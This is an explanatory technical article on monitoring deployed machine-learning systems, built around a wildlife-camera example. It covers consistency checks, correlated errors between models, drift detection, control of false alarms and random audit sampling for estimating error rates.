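*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes teams that write similar checks because they have no ground truth. Some compare how often a model gives each answer with what they know about the subject. For a wildlife camera, such a check might flag a day on which the model reports elephants in half the pictures. Other teams would like rules for particular situations, but much of the knowledge these rules need has not yet been written down.

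A rule about what is unlikely, rather than impossible, is better used to request a second look than to delete a report. For example, most reports of a species outside its known range will probably be errors, but a few could be the discoveries that biologists most want.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies a consistency check to a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A language model compares the two. If the reasoning is about keeping to the lane but the path leaves it, at least one of them is wrong. Opus 5.5, a large commercial model, had an F1 score of 0.61 when given the path as raw coordinates and 0.82 when given positions relative to the lane, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms about curved roads. A model with four billion parameters scored 0.71 with the lane positions and is more promising for use inside a vehicle.

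Consistency is only a rough guide to safety, however. Among 100 paths that people had labelled, 7 of the 9 unsafe ones contradicted the reasoning, but so did 19 of the 91 safe ones. Even a perfect consistency check would have missed two unsafe paths, and almost three quarters of its warnings would have been false alarms.

### A rock that is always an animal

A check whose flags are mostly correct may still miss many errors. Kang and colleagues paid a labelling company to mark the vehicles in 1,000 random video frames, then checked all 469 labels by hand and found 32 mistakes. An assertion that looked for objects whose label changed between frames caught four of them, or 12.5%. The share could be higher elsewhere, because random frames may give such a check little to compare and models make different mistakes from human labellers.

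A mistake that repeats in every picture will pass a consistency check. Suppose that 20 of the example camera's 60 daily false alarms come from moving shadows, each reported in only one picture. The other 40 come from one rock. Low sun gives the rock the outline of an animal for about six minutes every afternoon, and the camera, which takes a picture roughly every nine seconds, reports an animal 40 times in a row.

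The appear check flags the 20 shadows but passes the rock, because an animal could easily stay for six minutes. Every flagged case is an error, so the precision is 100%. But the check catches only a third of the false alarms and 13% of the camera's 157 errors.

A consistency check can even add errors. If the model correctly labels the rock "empty" in just one of those pictures, the flicker check flags the gap. Kang and colleagues' software lets a developer fill such gaps with a box averaged from nearby frames. That makes sense for a flickering car, but here it would replace the only right answer with another false alarm.

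If a detector keeps mistaking a rock for an animal, the error can be caught by assuming that something which never moves is probably not an animal. MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination package* uses this approach. It treats boxes that overlap by more than a set amount as the same detection, and marks a place as suspicious if one camera has produced too many of them there. It can ignore very large boxes, which are often animals filling the frame. A person then removes real animals, such as a sleeping deer, from the list of suspicious detections, and another program deletes the detections still on the list.

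Together, the two checks would find all 60 of the example camera's false alarms but none of its 97 missed events, because a missed animal leaves no box to compare. Neighbouring pictures can help if the model finds the same animal in one of them. The Ontario Ministry of Natural Resources ran MegaDetector on 193,226 images and, with a cautious setting, could discard 38% of them while losing 1.4% of the 12,530 that were not empty. Grouping pictures that the same animal had triggered "dramatically improved performance", presumably because a clear view of an animal in one picture is good evidence that it is also in a neighbouring picture where grass hides most of it.

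Catching an animal that the model misses in every picture requires a different kind of monitor. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for LIDAR detectors that looks for signs of a missed object in the detector's middle layers. It summarises the layers' activity with five statistics per channel and tracks these over several frames, since failures often develop gradually as one object hides another or a sensor degrades. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used single frames.

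### When two sensors miss the same thing

Kang and colleagues also used nuScenes to test their sensor agreement check. The 98% precision they found does not show how often both models miss the same object. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured this with newer detectors. It ran a camera model and a LIDAR model separately and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table below is the product of the two models' miss rates, which is the share of objects both would miss if their misses were independent.

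| Distance from the vehicle | Both found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Neither, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 71% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| 10–30 m | 46% | 34% | 20% | 13% |
| 30–50 m | 30% | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| Over 50 m | 19% | 23% | 58% | 48% |
| All objects | 38% | 31% | 31% | 21% |

An agreement check could flag the 31% of objects that only one model found, but not the 31% that neither found. The two models miss the same objects more often than chance would predict, even among objects at similar distances. Small size and obstructions probably affect both sensors. Both models missed 46% of bicycles, the hardest of the listed objects, compared with 23% of cars.

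These shares depend on the detectors, and a stronger pair would miss less. Cao and colleagues also count an object as found only if the model's box overlaps its labelled position enough, so the model may have detected some of the "missed" objects but placed the box badly. The study does not cover false alarms. Its most practical result is a map of how reliable each sensor is at each distance and direction, given the density of laser points there. With such a map, an engineer could decide that when neither sensor detects anything, this is good evidence that the road is empty at five metres but very weak evidence at sixty.

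Sensors can also disagree when neither model is at fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists clocks that drift out of step, poor alignment between sensors and parts that warp in the heat. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, their data will show a car moving at 20 metres a second in two positions, two metres apart. Flagging the disagreement is still useful, but the problem needs a mechanical or software fix rather than a new model.

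A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own movement. If the camera's data differs from the prediction much more than the radar's does, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

### A supervisor for each model

Most wildlife cameras have no LIDAR, but many could consult a remote model. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) pairs both the local and the remote model with a *supervisor*, a program that decides whether to trust the model's answer. As in ordinary offloading, the device sends an input to the remote model only if the local model's confidence is too low. The remote model's answer must then pass a separate threshold. If it fails,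 the system raises a warning or falls back on a safe default.

Weiss and Tonella illustrate this with a wildlife camera. In fog, the local model labels an animal "beaver" with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to the remote model, which correctly labels it "deer". After a storm covers the lens with mud, neither model makes a confident prediction, and the park administration receives a warning with the picture attached. Several such warnings in a short time would justify sending a ranger to clean the camera.

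Tests of the design covered image classification, question answering and two text-classification tasks. On film reviews, the remote model alone classified 89.5% correctly. With both supervisors and 55% of reviews going to the remote model, the system accepted 92% of its answers, and 92% of those were right. A supervised local model accepted a similar share of its answers, but only 82% of those were right.

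In the classification tests, however, the local supervisor was a confidence threshold, so confident local mistakes never reached the remote model. All 57 of the example camera's high-confidence errors would stay on the device. An engineer could catch some of these errors by also letting model assertions trigger uploads. If a repeat-detection check sent one picture of the rock, a correct reply from the remote model would resolve all 40 reports.

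### Models that fail together

The remote model is a useful check only if it is right in some cases where the local model is wrong. Suppose it misses 10% of animals, or 34 of the day's 337. If its misses are unrelated to the local model's, it would find about 87 of the 97 animals that the local model misses. If the local model also misses all 34, the remote model would find only 63 of the 97, although its accuracy is the same. The example camera has only two labels, so the models agree whenever both are wrong.

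Two models can make different mistakes, so using both can be more accurate than using the larger one alone. In Weiss and Tonella's question-answering experiment, sending 59% of the answerable questions to the remote model produced 72.2% exact answers, compared with 69.5% when the remote model answered everything. The small model must therefore have been right on some questions that the far larger one got wrong. Weiss and Tonella also found a slight gain on film reviews, but no notable gain on images.

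Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, the latter even after allowing for company. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

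Shared mistakes also distort measurements of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the ground truth, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors that both models made counted as correct. An operator who grades a local model against a remote one could underestimate the local model's errors in the same way. Kim and colleagues recommend using real labels to correct the figures for each pair of models.

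*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models making rough numerical estimates tended to err on the same items and in the same direction. The average correlation between pairs of models was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Averaging more models would not remove an error that they all share. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding about companies. The overlap could come from similar training text or from something about the questions themselves.

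*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies similar training data as a likely cause of correlated errors, along with a shared foundation model (a large general model that engineers adapt to particular tasks). The local and remote models in an edge system can easily come to share either of these. Weiss and Tonella suggest having the remote model label inputs that are difficult for the local model, then training the local model on them. This might well make the local model more accurate, but the local model would also learn some of the remote model's mistakes, so the remote model would be less able to catch its errors.

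### What happens afterwards

Later events can expose a mistake that every model shares. A ranger who follows up an elephant alert and finds fresh dung has good evidence that the alert was right. A farmer who finds trampled maize after a night without alerts has probably found an event the system missed. In companies, product teams and analysts often notice errors while working. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner says in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*.

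Such feedback is often late. If the farmer reports the damage after five days, the example camera will have taken another 50,000 pictures. If each picture is one megabyte, the camera would need about 50 gigabytes of storage to still have those from that night.

Feedback also covers some decisions much better than others. Someone whose watch warns of high blood pressure can check it with a cuff the same evening, but a case the watch misses may go undiagnosed for years. A school's weapons scanner reportedly missed a knife, and the error was discovered only because somebody used the knife.

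An alert can also change the outcome that would have confirmed it. If a ranger drives the elephant away before it reaches the crops, the field is undamaged, just as it would be after a false alarm. An operator who judged alerts by crop damage would count some of the most useful ones as mistakes. Asking the ranger to record what they found on arrival is safer.

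## How can an operator tell that a device or a fleet has become less accurate?

The example camera normally makes about 500 low-confidence decisions a day. If it makes 900 one day, the increase suggests that something has changed, even though no single picture proves that anything is wrong. The cause could be fog, a dirty lens or a passing herd, and the camera may still be just as accurate. An operator can often detect such a change without labels, but finding out whether the decisions have become worse is harder and sometimes requires checking some pictures.

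### Three kinds of change

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works and describes three kinds of drift. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. If grass grows up in front of the example camera, the pictures become greener and the model's confidence may fall, but the correct label for a picture of an impala is still "animal". The operator can detect this drift without labels by tracking colour, brightness or confidence.

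*Label drift* is a change in how often each answer is the right one. Suppose a migration doubles the number of pictures with animals from 337 to 674 a day, and each animal is as easy to recognise as before. The camera would correctly report 480 of them, miss 194 and raise 58 false alarms. Its accuracy would fall from 98.4% to 97.5% and its precision would rise from 80% to 89%, although the model had not changed. The operator would see the number of reports rise from 300 to 538, but could not tell from that rise alone whether more animals had arrived or the camera had started mistaking shadows for animals.

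*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Suppose a herder's cattle pass the camera every day, and the park decides it no longer wants reports of them. Every cattle report is now a false alarm, but the pictures, the reports and the confidence scores have not changed. Only new labels or a complaint from a ranger would reveal the problem.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. Two programs predict whether an example comes from an old period or a recent one. The first uses only the input, and if it predicts well, the inputs have changed. The second also uses the right answer, and if this improves its predictions, the relation has changed. In Oda's tests on artificial data, a rival detector that used only inputs missed every change in the relation.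 Oda's method needs labels to detect these changes, and when the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected the changes 1,000 examples later.

Oda argues that the decision to retrain should depend on whether only the inputs have changed or their relation to the correct outputs has changed. After one change in that relation, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After a change in the inputs alone, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the model in that test already coped well with the new inputs. Artificial fog, frost and noise also change only the inputs, yet they made Ghanathe and Wilton's networks far less accurate. An operator who never retrained after a change in the inputs would leave such losses of accuracy uncorrected.

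### Comparing two sets of confidence scores

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) measures how different two sets of numbers are. An operator can use it to compare recent confidence scores with scores from a period when the camera worked well. Here are ten invented scores from each, in order:

- Clear week: 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99
- This morning: 0.61, 0.68, 0.72, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86, 0.87, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99

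For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that score. It then takes the largest gap between the two shares at any one score.

| Score | Clear week: share at or below | This morning: share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.87 | 0% | 70% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The largest gap is 0.7. If nothing had changed, a gap this large or larger would appear in about 1.2% of such comparisons, so the operator can reasonably suspect a change. A gap of 0.6 or more would appear about 5.2% of the time.

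The gap needed for an alarm shrinks as the samples grow. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it is about 0.19 with 100 scores in each set and 0.02 with 10,000, so comparing two full days from the example camera could detect a change far too small to matter. The test also assumes that the scores are independent, but pictures taken nine seconds apart often show the same bush in the same light. False alarms will therefore be more common than the calculated 5%, and an operator should check how much the gap varies between ordinary days before choosing a threshold.

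### Changes that do no harm

Accuracy can stay the same even when the inputs change a lot. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a calibration monitor that can even raise an alarm because a model has become better calibrated.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful changes. Their method, D3M, checks whether slightly different versions of a model would still give the same answers. D3M's last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score, so a program can draw many alternative answers without rerunning the whole network.

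The engineer trains this model on labelled data and calibrates the monitor on held-out examples from the same source. For example, given a batch of 50 pictures, the monitor takes the model's average prediction for each picture as the normal answer. It then draws 100 alternative sets of 50 answers and finds the set that disagrees most with the normal answers. If that set differs on four pictures, the maximum disagreement is 8%. The monitor repeats this for many batches to find which values are usual.

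After deployment, the monitor makes the same calculation for each new batch. If 90% of the calibration batches had a maximum disagreement below 12%, a new batch with nine disagreements out of 50, or 18%, would raise an alarm. The monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, and it does not retrain anything on the device.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. They ran a heart-disease model on patients from other hospitals, a CIFAR-10 classifier on a newly collected set of similar pictures, and a cancer detector on tissue slides that other hospitals had stained and scanned. They compared eight methods, and the table shows how often three of them detected the problem. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and fine-tunes models during monitoring.

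| Test | Batch size | Deep ensemble | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 64% | 82% | 69% |
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 10 | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 68% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 14% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 82% | 96% | 99% |

D3M is competitive with Detectron and would be much easier to run on an edge device, but its results are erratic. On heart disease data, its detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and it did worse with batches of 20 than with batches of 10.

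In the most relevant test for harmless change, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it over later half-years. The records changed over time but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the test data, performance fell clearly and every method detected the drop.

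D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the change. Its calculation uses only the inputs, so it could not detect the park's decision about cattle. It would also miss a fault that made every version of the model give the same wrong answer. By design, it raises an alarm for about one in ten batches when nothing has changed.

### When to retrain

An alarm is more useful if it helps the operator decide what to do. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) turn the alarm into a retraining rule for wireless systems, where new labels are scarce. They tested it on working out a device's outdoor position from Bluetooth signal strengths and on recognising faults in wireless links.

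Their first detector, CFPT, starts by running the deployed model on a new batch and keeping the answers with at least 90% confidence. It treats these answers as if they were correct labels. It then trains a small helper model on the original labelled data for five rounds, recording an F1 score after each. A copy of the helper trains for five more rounds on the new batch with its borrowed labels. The *utility score* is the average difference between the two sets of F1 scores, ignoring the sign:

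utility = average of |F1 on original data − F1 on new data|

Suppose the helper scores 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on the original data and its copy scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.33 on the new data. The differences average 0.59, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the detector recommends retraining. An operator can lower the threshold to catch more problems or raise it to retrain less often.

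The other detector, TabAutoDrift, trains two networks on the original data, one of which has already learned the structure of the new data without labels. It then uses the same formula to compare their F1 scores on the original data. It does not use the deployed model's answers.

For the Bluetooth task, Tziouvaras and colleagues trained the deployed model on 10 of 25 positions. They then created 30 new batches. In ten of these, 10% to 55% of the signals came from unknown positions. For the link task, they trained the model on three of five classes, and five of the eight new batches included the other two. DDM, CUSUM and ADWIN are established change detectors.

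| Detector | Bluetooth: changes found | Bluetooth: false alarms | Links: changes found | Links: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| CFPT | 8 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| DDM | 7 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| CUSUM | 7 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| ADWIN | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

These results are promising, but CFPT's perfect score on links comes from only eight batches. DDM normally uses a model's known mistakes, but here it had to use falling confidence instead. The researchers also scored each decision partly by how much retraining would have improved the deployed model. On that measure, TabAutoDrift's lead was smaller for the Bluetooth task, at 4.4 to ADWIN's 4.0.

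The utility score measures how differently a helper model learns from the old and new data. Despite its name, it does not include the cost of retraining or directly estimate the benefit. The tests covered only the appearance of new classes, so it is unclear whether 0.5 would be a sensible threshold for fog or a worn sensor. Both detectors need the original data and took 9 to 19 seconds on a computer with a graphics card, so they suit a server better than a small device.

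### How Nazar looks for a cause

Nazar, a phone-monitoring system by Hao and colleagues, combines weak evidence from many devices. Each phone flags an input as possible drift whenever the model's confidence is below 0.9. In a test with equal numbers of clean and damaged images, the best F1 score for this rule was 0.73, so many individual flags are wrong.

Hao and colleagues also tried a KS test on batches of confidence scores. It did slightly better than the threshold for batches of more than four scores, and worse for smaller ones. They kept the threshold because it is hard to decide how long to wait for a batch and which scores to combine. The example camera would fill a batch of ten in 90 seconds, but a phone that takes two wildlife pictures a day, the average in one of their simulations, would need five days. Its owner might travel to another country in that time.

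The phone sends the result to the cloud in a log entry with details such as the phone's identity and location, the time and the model version. The cloud can add the weather from an outside service. Hao and colleagues illustrate the next step with an animal classifier on two phones.

| Place | Weather | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | Yes |
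| New York | Snow | Yes |
| Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

Nazar searches for conditions that often occur with flags. Both snowy entries have flags, compared with one of the three clear entries, so a flag is three times as likely in snow, a *risk ratio* of 3. New York's risk ratio is 1.33, because two of its three entries have flags, compared with one of Helsinki's two. By default, Nazar considers a condition only if its risk ratio is at least 1.1 and at least 51% of its entries have flags. The condition must also appear in at least 1% of all entries and at least 1% of flagged entries. Both "snow" and "New York" meet all four requirements.

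Nazar then removes overlapping explanations. It merges "snow in New York" into "snow" because the location adds nothing. It then removes the flags from all snowy entries and checks New York again. Only one of the three New York entries is still flagged, and that share is below 51%, so Nazar keeps snow as the only cause.

Next, it adapts the model to that cause without labels. It takes uploaded pictures from snowy places and adjusts a small part of the network until the network's answers on those pictures become more confident. For one common network, this part is 0.4 MB, compared with 92 MB for the whole model, so sending it to phones uses little data. Each phone keeps several versions and uses the one that best matches its current conditions.

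Hao and colleagues tested this on animal pictures, both clean and with 16 kinds of artificial damage. Average accuracy was 38.7% without adaptation, 42.4% with one model adapted to all the conditions together, and 61.5% with a separate model for each cause. The test assumed that the cause was always identified correctly, and using the wrong model could greatly reduce accuracy. A model adapted to fog was right 67% of the time in fog, but only 27% of the time on clean pictures and 16% on other kinds of damage.

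Hao and colleagues tested the full system, including the search for causes, on 27,604 images cut from photographs taken by cars in European cities. They added artificial rain, snow and fog to match real weather records from early 2020. Nazar improved accuracy by an average of 15% over the alternatives they tested. They presumably mean percentage points, because they use the percent sign that way elsewhere. These figures are from the 2023 version of the paper, and the final version was published in 2025 at ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference.

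However, in a test where each place had a different mix of common and rare animals, Nazar did no better than adapting one model to everything when the weather damage was moderate. Using confidence for both detection and adaptation is also risky. After adaptation, the phones flagged damaged pictures no more often than clean ones, as Hao and colleagues wanted, but training a model to be more confident could also stop the flags without making its answers right. An operator should therefore check the adapted model on some labelled pictures.

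### A dirty lens or a change of season

A change test can show that a camera's data are different, but not why. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes between a change in the world, a faulty sensor and data damaged in transit. It does this using a limit on how fast the measured quantity can physically change. Similarly, vegetation does not grow over a camera lens in one night, so a sudden change is more likely to mean that an elephant has knocked the camera.

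In Help Net Security's *Edge computing's biggest lie*, Piotr Buliński, chief technology officer of the device-management company Qbee, recommends comparing each device with its peers and with its own history. If one device in a fleet of 1,000 reports impossible temperatures, that device is the place to start an investigation.

Suppose 20 similar cameras stand in the same valley, and each normally makes 5% of its decisions with low confidence. In November, the typical share rises to 9%, but on one camera it rises to 20%. The operator can subtract the change that all the cameras share:

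(20% − 5%) − (9% − 5%) = 11 percentage points

The shared rise of four points is probably seasonal, and the other 11 points suggest a problem with that camera. One recent picture from it might be enough to show mud on the lens.

| Where the change appears | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, gradually | Dirt, plants, a failing sensor | A recent picture from it |
| One camera, suddenly | A knock, water damage | A picture from before and after |
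| Every camera in one valley | Weather, season, smoke | Weather records and last year's data |
| Every camera with one model version | A faulty update | Cameras that still run the old version |
| Every camera with one type of lens | A manufacturing fault | Purchase records |

The comparison fails if the cameras are not similar, since the same dry spell will affect a camera at a waterhole and one in dense forest differently. It also depends on what the log contains. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one manufacturer. If the log does not list the lens, Nazar might identify the phone model or the location as the cause instead, and a person would have to find the real one.

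Seasonal change is easy to mistake for a fault if the reference data cover only part of the year. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) shows that Bluetooth signals differ between winter and spring even at the same position with the same pair of transceivers. Where possible, an operator should compare November's data with data from the previous November. A new fleet has no such history, so its operator should expect more false alarms in the first year.

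### The cost of false alarms

Even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, if an operator runs it daily on 1,000 healthy devices. If two devices do fail each day and the test catches both, ten of the day's twelve alarms will still be false. Testing brightness, confidence and the number of reports separately would roughly triple the false alarms.

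Poorly chosen thresholds can cause many more false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. One detector, the *population stability index*, is a common industry measure that sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each. With the usual threshold and 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average, and with more records it raised almost none. Fifty records leave only about five per bin, so chance alone can change the shares considerably.

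The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 devices and a total rate of 1%, each device's test gets a rate of 0.001%. The chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet is then at most 1% a day. However, real problems have to be larger before the test detects them. For a KS test with 100 scores in each set, the gap needed for an alarm rises from about 0.23 to 0.35. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in the simulation, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without it. Those results therefore don't support the correction, although the mathematics behind it is sound.

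Operators who can tolerate a few false alarms can use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the devices by how unlikely their results would be if nothing had changed, starting with the most unlikely. To keep the expected false share to 10% among 1,000 devices, it finds the last device whose probability is no more than its rank × 0.0001, then flags that device and all those ranked above it. If 50 devices had probabilities below 0.005, it would flag at least those 50. The procedure is more sensitive than Bonferroni when many devices fail at once.

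Operators can also wait for a second alarm, which adds a day's delay. If the results on different days were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, or about one false alarm every ten days across the fleet. But the results are often not independent. If a camera's reference pictures come from an unusually sunny week, it may raise the same false alarm every day.

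Grouping related alarms reduces the work further. If fog sets off alarms on 200 cameras in one valley, the operator needs only one message about the valley. Nazar's search for shared conditions does this grouping automatically. A group alarm should still list any camera that differs sharply from the others, so that the operator doesn't miss one with mud on its lens.

None of these daily corrections stops false alarms from accumulating over the years. One solution is a test that stays valid however often the operator checks it. Oda uses one that works like betting. Each device starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and a program repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If the alarm is set to go off when the stake reaches 100, a healthy device has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it. Across 1,000 healthy devices, that is an average of at most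 ten false alarms over the whole monitoring period, compared with ten a day from the daily test.

The betting method's drawback is a slower response to real problems. Oda puts the extra delay at 20% in one place, but elsewhere gives delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long for clear changes. The method helps most in borderline cases. In these cases, ordinary repeated tests reached a verdict in 63% of Oda's runs, split almost evenly between "retrain" and "do not retrain", while the betting method waited for more evidence.

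## How can the error rate be measured when most data stays on the device?

If the example camera's operator checked only low-confidence pictures after a drift alarm, they would greatly overestimate the error rate. It is 20% among those pictures but 1.57% across all 10,000 decisions. The operator would also miss the 57 daily errors among the confident decisions, and wouldn't notice if a fault doubled them to 114, because the error rate among the low-confidence pictures would still be 20%.

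### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Patients who test positive for a disease are more likely to have the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so a study that counts only patients with a biopsy includes too few of the people the test missed. This makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for it in the journal *Biometrics* in 1983.

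The same correction works for the camera. Suppose the operator uses the day's 200 uploads to check 100 of the 300 animal reports and 100 of the 9,700 images labelled "empty". On average, the checked reports will include 80 real animals, and the checked "empty" images will include one animal the camera missed. The camera reported 80 of these 81 animals, so its recall appears to be 99%, but the true figure is 71%.

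To correct this, the operator scales each group up to its full size before combining them. Each checked report stands for three reports, which gives 240 animals. Each checked "empty" image stands for 97, which gives 97 missed animals. Recall is then 240 out of 337, or 71%.

The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the checked ones resemble the unchecked ones. In a hospital this is often doubtful, because a doctor may order a biopsy for someone who tested negative but looks ill. A camera operator can meet the assumption more easily by checking pictures at random, since fetching a picture harms nobody, whereas no doctor would take biopsies from healthy people at random.

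### Giving every decision a known chance

An *audit sample* is a set of inputs that a device picks at random, with known probabilities, for somebody to check. The probabilities can differ from one input to another, but none can be zero. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed how to turn such a sample into an estimate that is right on average. Each error found counts as one divided by its chance of being checked:

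estimated errors = sum of (1 / chance of being checked), over all the errors found

An error that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, because on average nine others like it went unchecked.

Suppose the operator of the example camera checks 150 low-confidence decisions and 50 high-confidence ones.

| | Decisions | Checked | Weight of each error | Errors found, on average | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
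| Low confidence | 500 | 150 | 3.33 | 30 | 100 |
| High confidence | 9,500 | 50 | 190 | 0.3 | 57 |

The estimate is correct on average, at 157, but it is almost never close to 157 on any single day. The 50 confident decisions include an average of 0.3 errors, and each error adds 190 to the estimate. On about 74% of days they will include no errors, and the estimate will be near 100. On about 22% of days they will include one, and the estimate will be about 290. Averaging over 30 days reduces this variation, and 95% of such averages would fall between about 120 and 194.

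The 150/50 split is also poor for measuring the error rate. The table below compares it with two other ways to use the same 200 checks. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true error rate.

| Low-confidence checks | High-confidence checks | Errors found per day | Standard error, one day | Standard error, 30-day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 30 | 104 | 19 |
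| 10 (a plain random sample) | 190 | 3 | 87 | 16 |
| 45 | 155 | 10 | 65 | 12 |

Checking mostly doubtful pictures finds ten times as many errors as a plain random sample but measures the error rate less precisely. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 9,500 confident decisions, and 50 checks are too few to reduce it enough. The best split still favours doubtful pictures, but only mildly. An operator who also wants many errors to learn from might accept the less precise estimate, as long as the device logs each picture's probability of being selected, which is needed to weight the results.

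Some existing systems nearly have an audit sample. In Hao and colleagues' system, phones upload 1% of their inputs, which for the example camera would be 100 images a day. These images would be enough to estimate an error rate if the phones chose them at random and somebody labelled them.

The "sentinel" clips that Fang and colleagues send from salmon rivers include some chosen at random and some that the model was uncertain about. Only the random clips have a known chance of selection, so an operator would have to analyse them separately to estimate the error rate. The system draws random clips from each type of viewing condition, such as clear water, turbid water or glare, so that experts see every type. The paper reports no error rate from the random clips.

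### Searching the "empty" images

The operator may care less about the total number of errors than about the number of missed animals, all of which are among the 9,700 images that the camera labels "empty". Suppose the operator checks 100 of these a day for 30 days. The 3,000 images will include about 30 missed animals, a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of

1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000) = 1% ± 0.36%

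or 0.64% to 1.36%. That corresponds to between 62 and 132 missed animals a day and a recall between 65% and 79%. If the operator spends the other 100 daily uploads on reports, the same month of work fixes precision to within about one percentage point of 80%. The estimate of recall is much looser because it depends on only 30 missed animals. Halving its interval would take four times as many checks, or four months.

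The device has to draw the 100 images each day from the whole day, because the first 100 after midnight would cover only 15 minutes of darkness. A random 15-minute block each day would avoid that bias, but nearly all the images in a block would show the same scene, so a month of them would provide far less information than 3,000 independent checks.

On about 37% of days, 100 "empty" images will contain no missed animals. Such a clean sample is much weaker evidence of a low miss rate than it seems. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 100 clean checks, the operator can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 3%. A rate of 3% would mean 291 missed animals a day, more than the 240 that the camera correctly reports.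 The operator would need 3,000 checks without a miss to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or about ten animals a day.

### Choosing each check by its likely error

*Active testing* extends the 45-and-155 split from two groups to individual inputs. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced it for cases in which unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive. A program picks one input at a time, with a higher chance for inputs on which the model is more likely to be wrong, and then corrects for having done so. When the checks cover only a small part of the pool, the weight of each checked input is approximately

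1 / (number of inputs left × chance of picking this one)

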